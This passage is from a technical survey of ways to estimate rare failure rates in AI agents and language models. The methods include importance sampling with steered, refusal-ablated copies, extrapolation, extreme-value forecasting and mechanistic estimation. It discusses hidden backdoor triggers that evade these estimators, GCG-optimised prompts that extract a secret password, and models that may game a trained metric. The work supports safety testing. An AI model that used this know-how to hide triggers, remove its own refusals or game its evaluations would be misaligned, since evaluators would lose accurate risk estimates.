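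Averaging the two estimates would usually give 0.00055, half the true rate. *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2009) warns that pooling draws with their original weights can do harm even when most of the proposals are good. The remedy, which *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) sets out for $N$ proposals with equal numbers of draws, is to weight every draw by the average of all the proposals:

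$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} q_j(x)}.$$

With the new weights, the same 250 draws from each copy give an estimate close to 0.0011, with a relative standard error of about 6%.

A third check uses failures the tester already has from users' reports, red-teaming or plain sampling. The tester runs each one through both models and computes its weight. One example of the second failure would have a weight of 1,000, compared with 0.0002 for the failures the copy normally produces. The tester would then see the gap without drawing any new samples. This works only for kinds of failure somebody has already found.

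### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Uesato and colleagues applied these ideas to testing trained agents in 2018. They studied a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and the simulated humanoid from an earlier section, which failed if it fell. The tester could choose the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose) but not the chance events that followed. Each run either failed or didn't, with no score for how close a safe run had come to failing, so methods such as multilevel splitting would not have worked well.

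They solved this by using records from training. An agent fails much more often early in training than at the end, and often in related ways. The search works as follows:

1. For each training episode, record the starting condition, the stage of training, any random noise added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a small network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
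3. Set the network's inputs to describe the finished agent.
4. Draw 1,000 random starting conditions for the car, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and compute the predicted probability for each.
5. Run the agent only from the condition with the highest prediction.
6. If it doesn't fail, return to step 4.

The next table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each entry is the median over five agents, with the range in brackets. Replay means rerunning the starting conditions that caused failures during training, then switching to naive sampling if none of them still causes a failure.

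| Task | Guided search | Replay | Naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | No failures from replay | 1,000 (200–2,700) |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |

For the humanoid, naive sampling took an expected 77 hours to find a failure, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The search used only starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, so every failure it found could occur in normal operation.

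To estimate the failure rate, the tester uses the predictor $f$ differently:

1. Draw a starting condition $x$ at random and keep it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. Otherwise, draw again.
2. Run the agent from each condition kept. If it fails, add $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$ to a running total.
3. Divide the total by the number of runs.
4. Multiply by the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over a large set of ordinary starting conditions, which requires no further runs of the agent.

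The square root appears because the same starting condition can lead to success or failure. If the true chance of failure from $x$ is $f_*(x)$, the variance depends on the sum of $p(x)^2 f_*(x)/q(x)$, which is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$. If the starting condition fully determines the outcome, $f_*$ is always 0 or 1, so the square root has no effect and the result is again the ideal proposal $q^*$.

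The predictor needs to rank the starting conditions well and get the ratios between its predictions roughly right. It doesn't have to get the overall failure rate right, because if all its predictions are 100 times too high, the errors cancel between steps 2 and 4.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs each method needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Driving took 750 runs with the predictor and 11,000 without it, and the humanoid took 15,000 and 510,000. They estimated the true rates separately by naive sampling of 5 million and 20 million episodes, so the comparison would have exposed a serious gap in the predictor's coverage. For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the number of runs 34-fold, compared with about 3,100-fold when the goal was to find a single failure. An accurate rate requires sampling all the common kinds of failure, whereas a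 search needs to find only one.

The estimator also helped choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. By the end of the naive test, 36 versions had never failed, so the tester could not rank them. The version chosen using the predictor-based test was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using the naive test. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the safest.

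The approach assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final one. If the final agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor may give those starting conditions a low score, and the estimate will probably be too low. Predictors trained on weaker agents tend to overestimate risk, which gives some protection. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running naive sampling alongside the guided test and using the naive estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

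### A steered copy of a language model

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to query risk. They keep the prompt fixed and use an unsafe version of the same model as the proposal distribution. They create this version by partially ablating the refusal direction, subtracting only a fraction $\lambda$ of each activation's component along it.

A higher $\lambda$ makes harmful answers more common but also moves the unsafe copy further from the real model, which makes the weights more variable. Two other settings bring the sampling closer to the real model. *Mixing* averages the two models' probabilities for each next token, with a share $\alpha$ for the real model. *Switching* uses the unsafe copy for only the first few tokens, and the real model generates the rest, so all later factors in the weight are exactly 1.

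Mixing the two models token by token gives less protection than the defensive mixture described above. The proposal can still produce every answer the real model can, but the weight of an answer with $T$ tokens can be as high as $(1/\alpha)^T$. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer keeps the weight at or below $1/\alpha$.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Find the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests.
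2. List possible values for the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point.
3. On a tenth of the requests, sample answers with randomly chosen settings, and have a judge model mark the harmful ones.
4. Score each combination of settings by how probable it makes those harmful answers, giving more weight to answers that the real model is more likely to produce.
5. Use the best combination to sample answers to every request, and compute the weighted estimate.

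The score in step 4 is a *cross-entropy*:

$$\hat{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\,h(x_i)\,\log q_\phi(x_i),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the three settings. The lowest score marks the proposal closest to $q^*$, as far as the sampled answers can show. The tester can reuse the same answers for every combination, so comparing settings requires no new sampling. But a harmful answer that none of the random settings produced has no influence on the choice.

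Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five models and 313 requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted answers with a brute-force estimate from 10,000 plain ones, and most estimates agreed closely. They report that the method matches brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. In the ideal example above, the reduction in samples at that rate was 10,000-fold, so better proposals may reduce the number needed much further.

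The method also worked for two milder faults, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). For these, the proposal distribution came from adding a vector for the trait instead of weakening refusal. On 20 leading but harmless questions per trait, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. The advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was rarer.

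### Where the estimates are hard to check

Brute-force sampling is a weak reference for rare failures, where importance sampling would be most useful. If it finds one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out every request for which brute force found no harmful answers, so the agreement for Olmo-3-7B comes from only about 56 of the 313 requests, all with failures common enough to appear in 10,000 tries.

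Some of the published estimates are far below that range. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated query risk is 5 in a trillion. This could be correct, or the steered copy could have missed the real model's most likely way of failing. Even 10,000 plain samples with no failures would only show that the rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. The plain-sampling check on reworded requests can't confirm estimates this small either, because it uses at most 200 answers to each request.

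The judge's false alarms distort the weighted estimate just as they distort plain counts of rare failures, and better sampling can't correct this. A judge that consistently misses some kinds of failure would also bias the choice of proposal distribution towards the failures it detects.

Steering requires access to the model's weights. A tester could make a proposal without that access by changing the prompt, but would still need the real model's probability for every token in the answer. Someone who sees only the text of a chatbot's replies therefore can't compute the importance weights.

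The experiments cover fixed prompts with a single reply. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the formula to models that reason before answering and to longer conversations, but have not tested either extension. The weight would have to cover all the reasoning or every turn, which could be thousands of tokens, and a conversation would also need a realistic simulation of the user.

### Training the unsafe copy

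Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful behaviour to build and tune their proposal, which may be impossible to get for a very rare failure. Yang and colleagues avoid needing such examples by training the unsafe copy with gradients. The tester supplies a *surrogate*, a smooth score that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete important data, the surrogate could be the probability that the agent issues the delete command.

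In each of 300 rounds, the method samples 128 outputs from the copy and adjusts the copy's weights to raise the surrogate, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty grows when the importance weights vary too much. After the last round, the copy stays fixed while the tester draws new samples for the estimate.

Yang and colleagues tested this on events whose true rates they could calculate precisely, such as whether GPT-2 small generates a particular token in the 50 tokens after "Once upon a time". At each position, the model gives a probability for that token even if the token doesn't appear. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives a reliable reference rate for events as rare as one in a billion.

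For ten such events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time. Naive sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the compute for training the copy, naive sampling used about 950 times as much compute as the method. For common events, training uses more compute than it saves. On one event with a rate of 2.6 in 1,000, the method used about 60 times as much compute as naive sampling.

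These tests also show what happens when the copy fails differently from the real model. Yang and colleagues trained a copy to produce the word "connect", then used it to estimate the probability that "connect" or some other word would appear. The error grew as they added alternatives that the copy had not learned to produce. Events that could happen in several ways were generally harder to estimate. The method needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than naive sampling when three words had to appear in a set order, but at most 196 times fewer when they could appear in any order.

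The measure testers use to score an estimator can hide such errors. Relative squared error, a common measure, assigns a penalty of only 1 to an estimate of zero, but 81 to an estimate ten times too high. For one token with a true rate near 1 in 10 billion, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet by this measure the token showed the largest improvement over naive sampling. Yang and colleagues instead count the factors of ten between the estimate and the truth, and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error. That suits safety testing better, because reporting a rate 100 times too low may do more harm than reporting it 100 times too high.

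## Estimating rates too small to observe

Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate of one in a billion, but only if the tester has a proposal distribution that produces the failure. Other methods estimate the rate from something more common, such as near misses, the failures of a less safe model, or the riskiest prompts in a small sample. Most of them assume that the rare failure continues a pattern visible in the common cases, which is wrong when the failure has a separate mechanism. For example, a model might have learned to obey any request that contains a particular string of characters. Ordinary prompts would not reveal this, because the model would treat a prompt containing half of the string the same as a prompt containing none of it.

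### Searching and extrapolating in small models

Wu and Hilton compared four methods for estimating how often a model outputs a given token on random inputs. They used transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers, which were small enough to measure the true rates by brute force. Each model always output its most likely next token. The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish words, with every token drawn independently. Wu and Hilton ran $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs per model and distribution to measure the rates, then usually picked 256 target tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The measured rates are uncertain at the bottom of that range, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

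Each method could call the model about $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times. With that many draws, naive sampling has a 48% chance of producing the most common of these tokens at least once, and about a 1 in 15,000 chance of producing the rarest.

Two of the methods are importance samplers that use gradients to find inputs leading to the target token. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) adjusts each position of the input separately. If $p_i$ is the original distribution at position $i$, the new one is

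$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right),$$

where $s_i(x_i)$ estimates, from average gradients, how much the token $x_i$ at that position raises the target's score. The constant $T$ controls how far the new distribution moves from the original. The method draws 256 inputs, updates $s_i$ from their gradients, and repeats this 256 times. Because it treats positions separately, it can't represent a model that outputs the target only when, say, the last two input tokens match.

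*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) scores the input as a whole:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right),$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the model's score for the target token $t$. There is no direct way to draw from this distribution, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position and uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, much as GCG does. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to $q$.

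The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't require an input that produces the target. *Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD) measures, for each ordinary input, how far the target's score falls below the highest score. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and estimates how often the gap would shrink to zero.

*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) works with the vector from which the model computes its token scores. It collects $n$ of these vectors and rescales them so that their components are uncorrelated. It then splits each into a part $a$ along one direction important for the target and a remainder $b$, and combines every $a$ with every $b$:

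$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \text{ makes the model output } t\}.$$

From 65,536 vectors this makes 4.3 billion combinations, enough in principle to see a one-in-a-billion event. The gain is largest when $a$ and $b$ contribute equally to the event. In an idealised bell-curve example with equal contributions, QLD needs only about 32,000 vectors for an event that rare. It needs about 100,000 if $b$ matters twice as much as $a$, and a billion if only $a$ matters, the same as naive sampling.

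Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $q$ of a true rate $p$ by the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The constant in the top row represents naive sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
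| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On average, the importance samplers did best at every model size, with ITGIS ahead on the smallest model and MHIS ahead on the other two. Wu and Hilton think MHIS did better on those two because larger models respond more to interactions between tokens. But scores varied widely between distributions. For example, on the 4-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55 on one distribution and 2.30 on another.

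QLD improved with more samples but levelled off before matching the importance samplers. Its remaining error comes from treating $a$ and $b$ as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

### Why Wu and Hilton still want extrapolation

An importance sampler has to find an input that causes the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, which scrambles any input into 256 bits. No feasible computation can find an input that gives a particular output, but it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs because the outputs behave like random numbers, each with a probability of about $2^{-256}$.

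Another proposed use for such estimates is to train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With an importance sampler, this amounts to adversarial training, but an estimate that doesn't need examples of failures could also reduce failures that no search has found.

However, neither QLD nor GLD would detect a hidden trigger. Both assume that the activations behind the failure are extreme or unusual combinations of ordinary ones. A trigger could produce activations far from any that ordinary inputs produce, and its frequency would be unrelated to the spread of ordinary activations. The importance samplers would also fail if a partial trigger had no effect on the target's score, because the gradient would not guide them toward the full trigger.

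When an importance sampler finds no triggering input, it estimates the rate as zero, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by passing each method's estimates $x$ through a fitted curve, $ax^c + b$. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) objects that fitting the curve requires the true rates, which a tester would not have. The scores in the table are therefore for estimates that have been corrected in a way that is unavailable in practice.

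Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. They also apply multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs, starting from vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. When the loss penalised over- and underestimates about equally, this splitting method beat the strongest earlier method on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and nearly tied with it on the 2-layer model. When the loss penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method depends on the fitted distribution, so it would give the wrong rate for a trigger that produces a different kind of activation.

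### Blending the model with a less safe one

*Logit path extrapolation* uses an unsafe copy of the model, but not as a proposal distribution. It blends the two models' token scores, or logits, at every step of the answer:

$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the unsafe copy, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the model under test. The tester measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request where compliance is common, then extends the trend to the original model:

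1. Start at $\alpha = 0.95$ and draw 10 answers. Lower $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05 until at least half the answers comply.
2. Go back up towards 1, drawing up to 100 answers at each step, and stop when none of them complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate against $\alpha$, using rates below 50%.
4. Read off the line's value at $\alpha = 1$.

A 2026 experiment tried this on Qwen 3 4B and a copy with the refusal direction removed, using HarmBench requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to distinguish requests that would get at least one compliant answer in 100,000 from those that would get none. Logit path extrapolation matched naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it also beat importance sampling. The importance sampler drew directly from the unsafe copy, without the tuned mixing and switching that Angell and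 colleagues use to control the weights.

The measure of success depended only on how each method ranked the requests. If every estimate had been ten times too low, the score would have been the same. The 30-fold saving is therefore good evidence that the method can pick out the riskier requests, but weaker evidence that it gets their rates right.

A simple case shows why the trend might be straight. Suppose the answer depends on a single choice between complying and refusing, with a compliance rate of $p_0$ in the unsafe copy and $p_1$ in the original. Blending the scores gives

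$$\log\frac{p_\alpha}{1-p_\alpha} = \alpha \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

which is exactly linear in $\alpha$. For small rates, the left side is almost equal to $\log p_\alpha$. But real answers involve many tokens and many ways of complying, so the formula does not guarantee a straight line. For Qwen 3 4B the line is an empirical regularity, and it may not hold for other models or behaviours.

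This extrapolation gives the wrong rate if the original model has its own way of failing. In the earlier example with two kinds of failure, the unsafe copy complies openly in half of its tries and leaks the information in a refusal once in a million. The original complies openly once in 10,000 tries and leaks in a refusal once in 1,000. If a single choice decides among these outcomes, the blend at $\alpha = 0.5$ complies openly about 1% of the time and leaks in a refusal about once in 22,000 tries. A tester drawing 100 answers per step would see only the open compliance. The fitted line would predict a total failure rate of about 1.7 in 10,000 for the original model, but the true rate is 11 in 10,000. The points would lie close to the line, so the tester could not detect the error from the fit.

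### Forecasting the riskiest of many prompts

A service receives far more prompts than a tester can try, and the riskiest of them may be much worse than anything in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how high the query risk will go. They convert the risk $p$ of each test prompt into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score higher than $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives conditions under which the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

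$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting $S = 1/n$ then gives the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed, and the corresponding risk:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

By this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\log p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a risk of at least 1 in a million and the riskiest has a risk of 1 in 10,000. The exponent of ten has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, so a line through those two points gives the following forecast:

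| Number of prompts | Risk of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (observed) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

Sampling any one prompt in this test 1,000 times would probably not produce a harmful answer, but the forecast risk across a million prompts is alarming.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance and computed the probability that Claude models from 2024 would give one specific harmful answer. They then used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast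 for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for the bell curve. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A tester can't tell in advance which forecasts will fall in that 28%.

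The probability of one fixed sentence is also a narrow measure, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and in all of them the test prompts came from the same source as the prompts used for the forecast.

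Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the query risks for this kind of forecast. They used 30% of their 7,725 prompts to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. The second set is only about 2.3 times as large as the first, so this is a mild test of extrapolation.

### When the riskiest prompts are of a different kind

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify three sources of error in these forecasts. The first is noise, because the ten highest scores vary from sample to sample. The second is curvature. The forecast is too low if the highest risks rise faster than the line, and too high if they rise more slowly. The third, which they call occupancy, arises when the larger set contains a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test set happens to lack. The line then describes only the common prompts, so the forecast can be far too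 low.

In one constructed example, a language model has to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately hard attempts to extract it, and 0.32% had endings that GCG had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the optimised ones, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecasts were too low, as expected.

The problem also occurs with prompts that real users wrote. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, it was off by a factor of about 63 when extrapolating from 250 prompts to only 2,050.

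Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting formula, because a better formula can't help if the scores on common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. They fine-tune the model so that a line fitted to a small set of prompts predicts the highest scores in a larger set, and they block updates that would improve the prediction by making prompts riskier. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold and lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

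This training needs a large set of prompts that already contains the rare kind, so it would not make a forecast account for a hidden trigger missing from that set. As with any training against a measurement, the model may also learn to score well without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked thousands of longer replies from the trained models and found no leaks.

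### Walking towards rare answers

The methods above that search for a rare output need gradients or an unsafe copy. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, instead use a technique from statistical physics that gradually pushes a model's own answers towards rare ones. The tester chooses a measurement $\phi(x)$ of the answer $x$, such as a toxicity score, and a bias $\lambda$. The target is the distribution

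$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}\,p(x)}{Z(\lambda)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's ordinary distribution and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A negative $\lambda$ favours answers with high values of $\phi$.

Because $Z(\lambda)$ is unknown, the method reaches this distribution through a Markov chain, a sequence in which each answer depends only on the one before:

1. Cut the current answer at a random token and let the model write a new ending.
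2. Compute $\phi$ for the new answer $x'$.
3. Accept the new answer with probability $\min\!\left(1,\, e^{-\lambda[\phi(x') - \phi(x)]}\right)$, with a correction if its length has changed. Otherwise, keep the old one.
4. Repeat many times, making $\lambda$ more extreme as the chain goes on.

In one example from Dorman and colleagues, $\phi$ measures how hard a text is to read. An answer describing the sky as radiant and dazzling scores 2.26, and a proposed new ending lowers the score to 0.91. With $\lambda = -0.1$, the chain accepts the change with probability $e^{-0.135} \approx 0.87$. Accepting some changes that lower the score keeps the chain from getting stuck on the first difficult sentence it finds.

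The tester runs many chains and discards the values of $\lambda$ at which the chains disagree. The tester then estimates each constant $Z(\lambda)$ from the overlap between the samples at different biases, and can use these constants to reweight all the samples to the model's ordinary distribution, as in importance sampling.

Dorman and colleagues tried this on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They measured how hard its stories were to read and how probable they were under the model. With about a million samples, they estimated probabilities as low as 1 in $10^{14}$, for which naive sampling would need about 100 million times as many samples. No direct sample is large enough to check the smallest of these estimates, and they have not yet applied the method to a safety measure or a larger model. The method doesn't require the model's weights, but the tester must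 be able to make the model continue from a partly written answer.

A chain reaches rare answers only if $\phi$ rises along the way. If $\phi$ is a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for everything else, the chain gets no guidance until it finds a harmful answer by chance. Chains can also miss a failure that has its own mechanism. Suppose ruder refusals score higher on $\phi$, while the dangerous answers begin in a friendly tone that scores low. Every chain may then move towards ruder refusals. The chains will agree with one another and pass the check, but the estimate will omit the dangerous answers.

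*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) also draws only from the original model, but spends more of the budget on unfinished answers that seem likelier to end in the rare event. One of its experiments shows that a method tuned to a narrow failure can underestimate the broader failure that matters. The experimenters set up two methods, both relying on proposal distributions, to estimate how often a story's toxicity score would pass 3. They then reused the same samples for a threshold of 1.5, where the true rate was about 5 in 10,000. The estimates were 62% and 33% too low, because the samples represented the most toxic stories better than the mildly toxic ones.

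### Calculating a rate from the network's structure

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes to calculate failure rates from a network's weights instead of observing its outputs. The Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, gives a simple illustration. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold together, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. If each holds once in a million inputs, the joint rate is

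$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Naive sampling would need about $10^{18}$ draws to see the catastrophe once. Estimating the three rates separately takes about three million draws, one million per condition. Each condition would then appear only about once, so the result would be rough. Using 100 million draws per condition would bring the standard error down to about 10% of each rate, and the total would still be a tiny fraction of $10^{18}$.

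The saving depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent. Suppose a hidden trigger appears in one input in 10 million and makes all three conditions hold at once. Each condition's rate rises only from 1 to 1.1 in a million, which the tester would not notice, but the joint rate rises to 1 in 10 million, 100 billion times the estimate. The Center therefore wants independence to be derived from an explanation of how the network works, not inferred from a lack of visible correlation.

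Its central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a context that sets the question. The principle holds that for every network design there is an estimator $G$, and for every set of weights an explanation $\pi$ not much longer than the weights themselves, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\right].$$

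The right-hand side is the error of naive sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ draws, and $G$ may take about as long as those draws would. The random context prevents a trivial solution where the explanation just contains the answer. $G$ must also be *mechanistic*, meaning it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. The Center has not yet formally defined this term.

The explanation need not make sense to a person, and it could be as large as the network. In a practical version of the conjecture, an algorithm would build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training. The principle is limited to matching sampling because some networks have little structure to exploit. The Center expects much better results on trained networks, which have more structure.

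### Random networks and the gap to trained ones

In May 2026, the Center reported a first success on wide networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers and have no attention heads. They estimated one particular network's average output over inputs drawn independently from a bell curve, without running the network on any input.

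Their method, *cumulant propagation*, describes the activations in each layer with summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they describe how the activations depart from one. The method starts from the known cumulants of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, ignoring any above a chosen order.

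For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, naive sampling needs a number of arithmetic operations proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method reduces this to $n/\varepsilon^2$ when the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the more common ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The current code also often takes longer to run than sampling, despite the saving in arithmetic.

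Cumulant propagation had a greater advantage for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random draws. Naive sampling with that budget is worse than guessing zero once the rate falls below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% at rates 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000. It still beat the other methods in the comparison until the rates were nearly 10,000 times lower.

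These results don't yet extend to trained networks. With random weights, the activations of a wide network stay close to a bell curve, so the low-order cumulants hold most of the information. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would discard them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation after each step of training to include the cumulants that have become important.

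A hidden trigger would be a hard test of that step. If the model responds only when ten specific characters appear together, no pair or triple of them has any effect, and the low-order statistics barely change. An estimator that ignored high orders would miss the trigger as completely as a random test does. An explanation that followed training closely might record the trigger when the weights that detect it formed, even if nobody saw the model respond to it. No one has yet built such an explanation for a trained language model.
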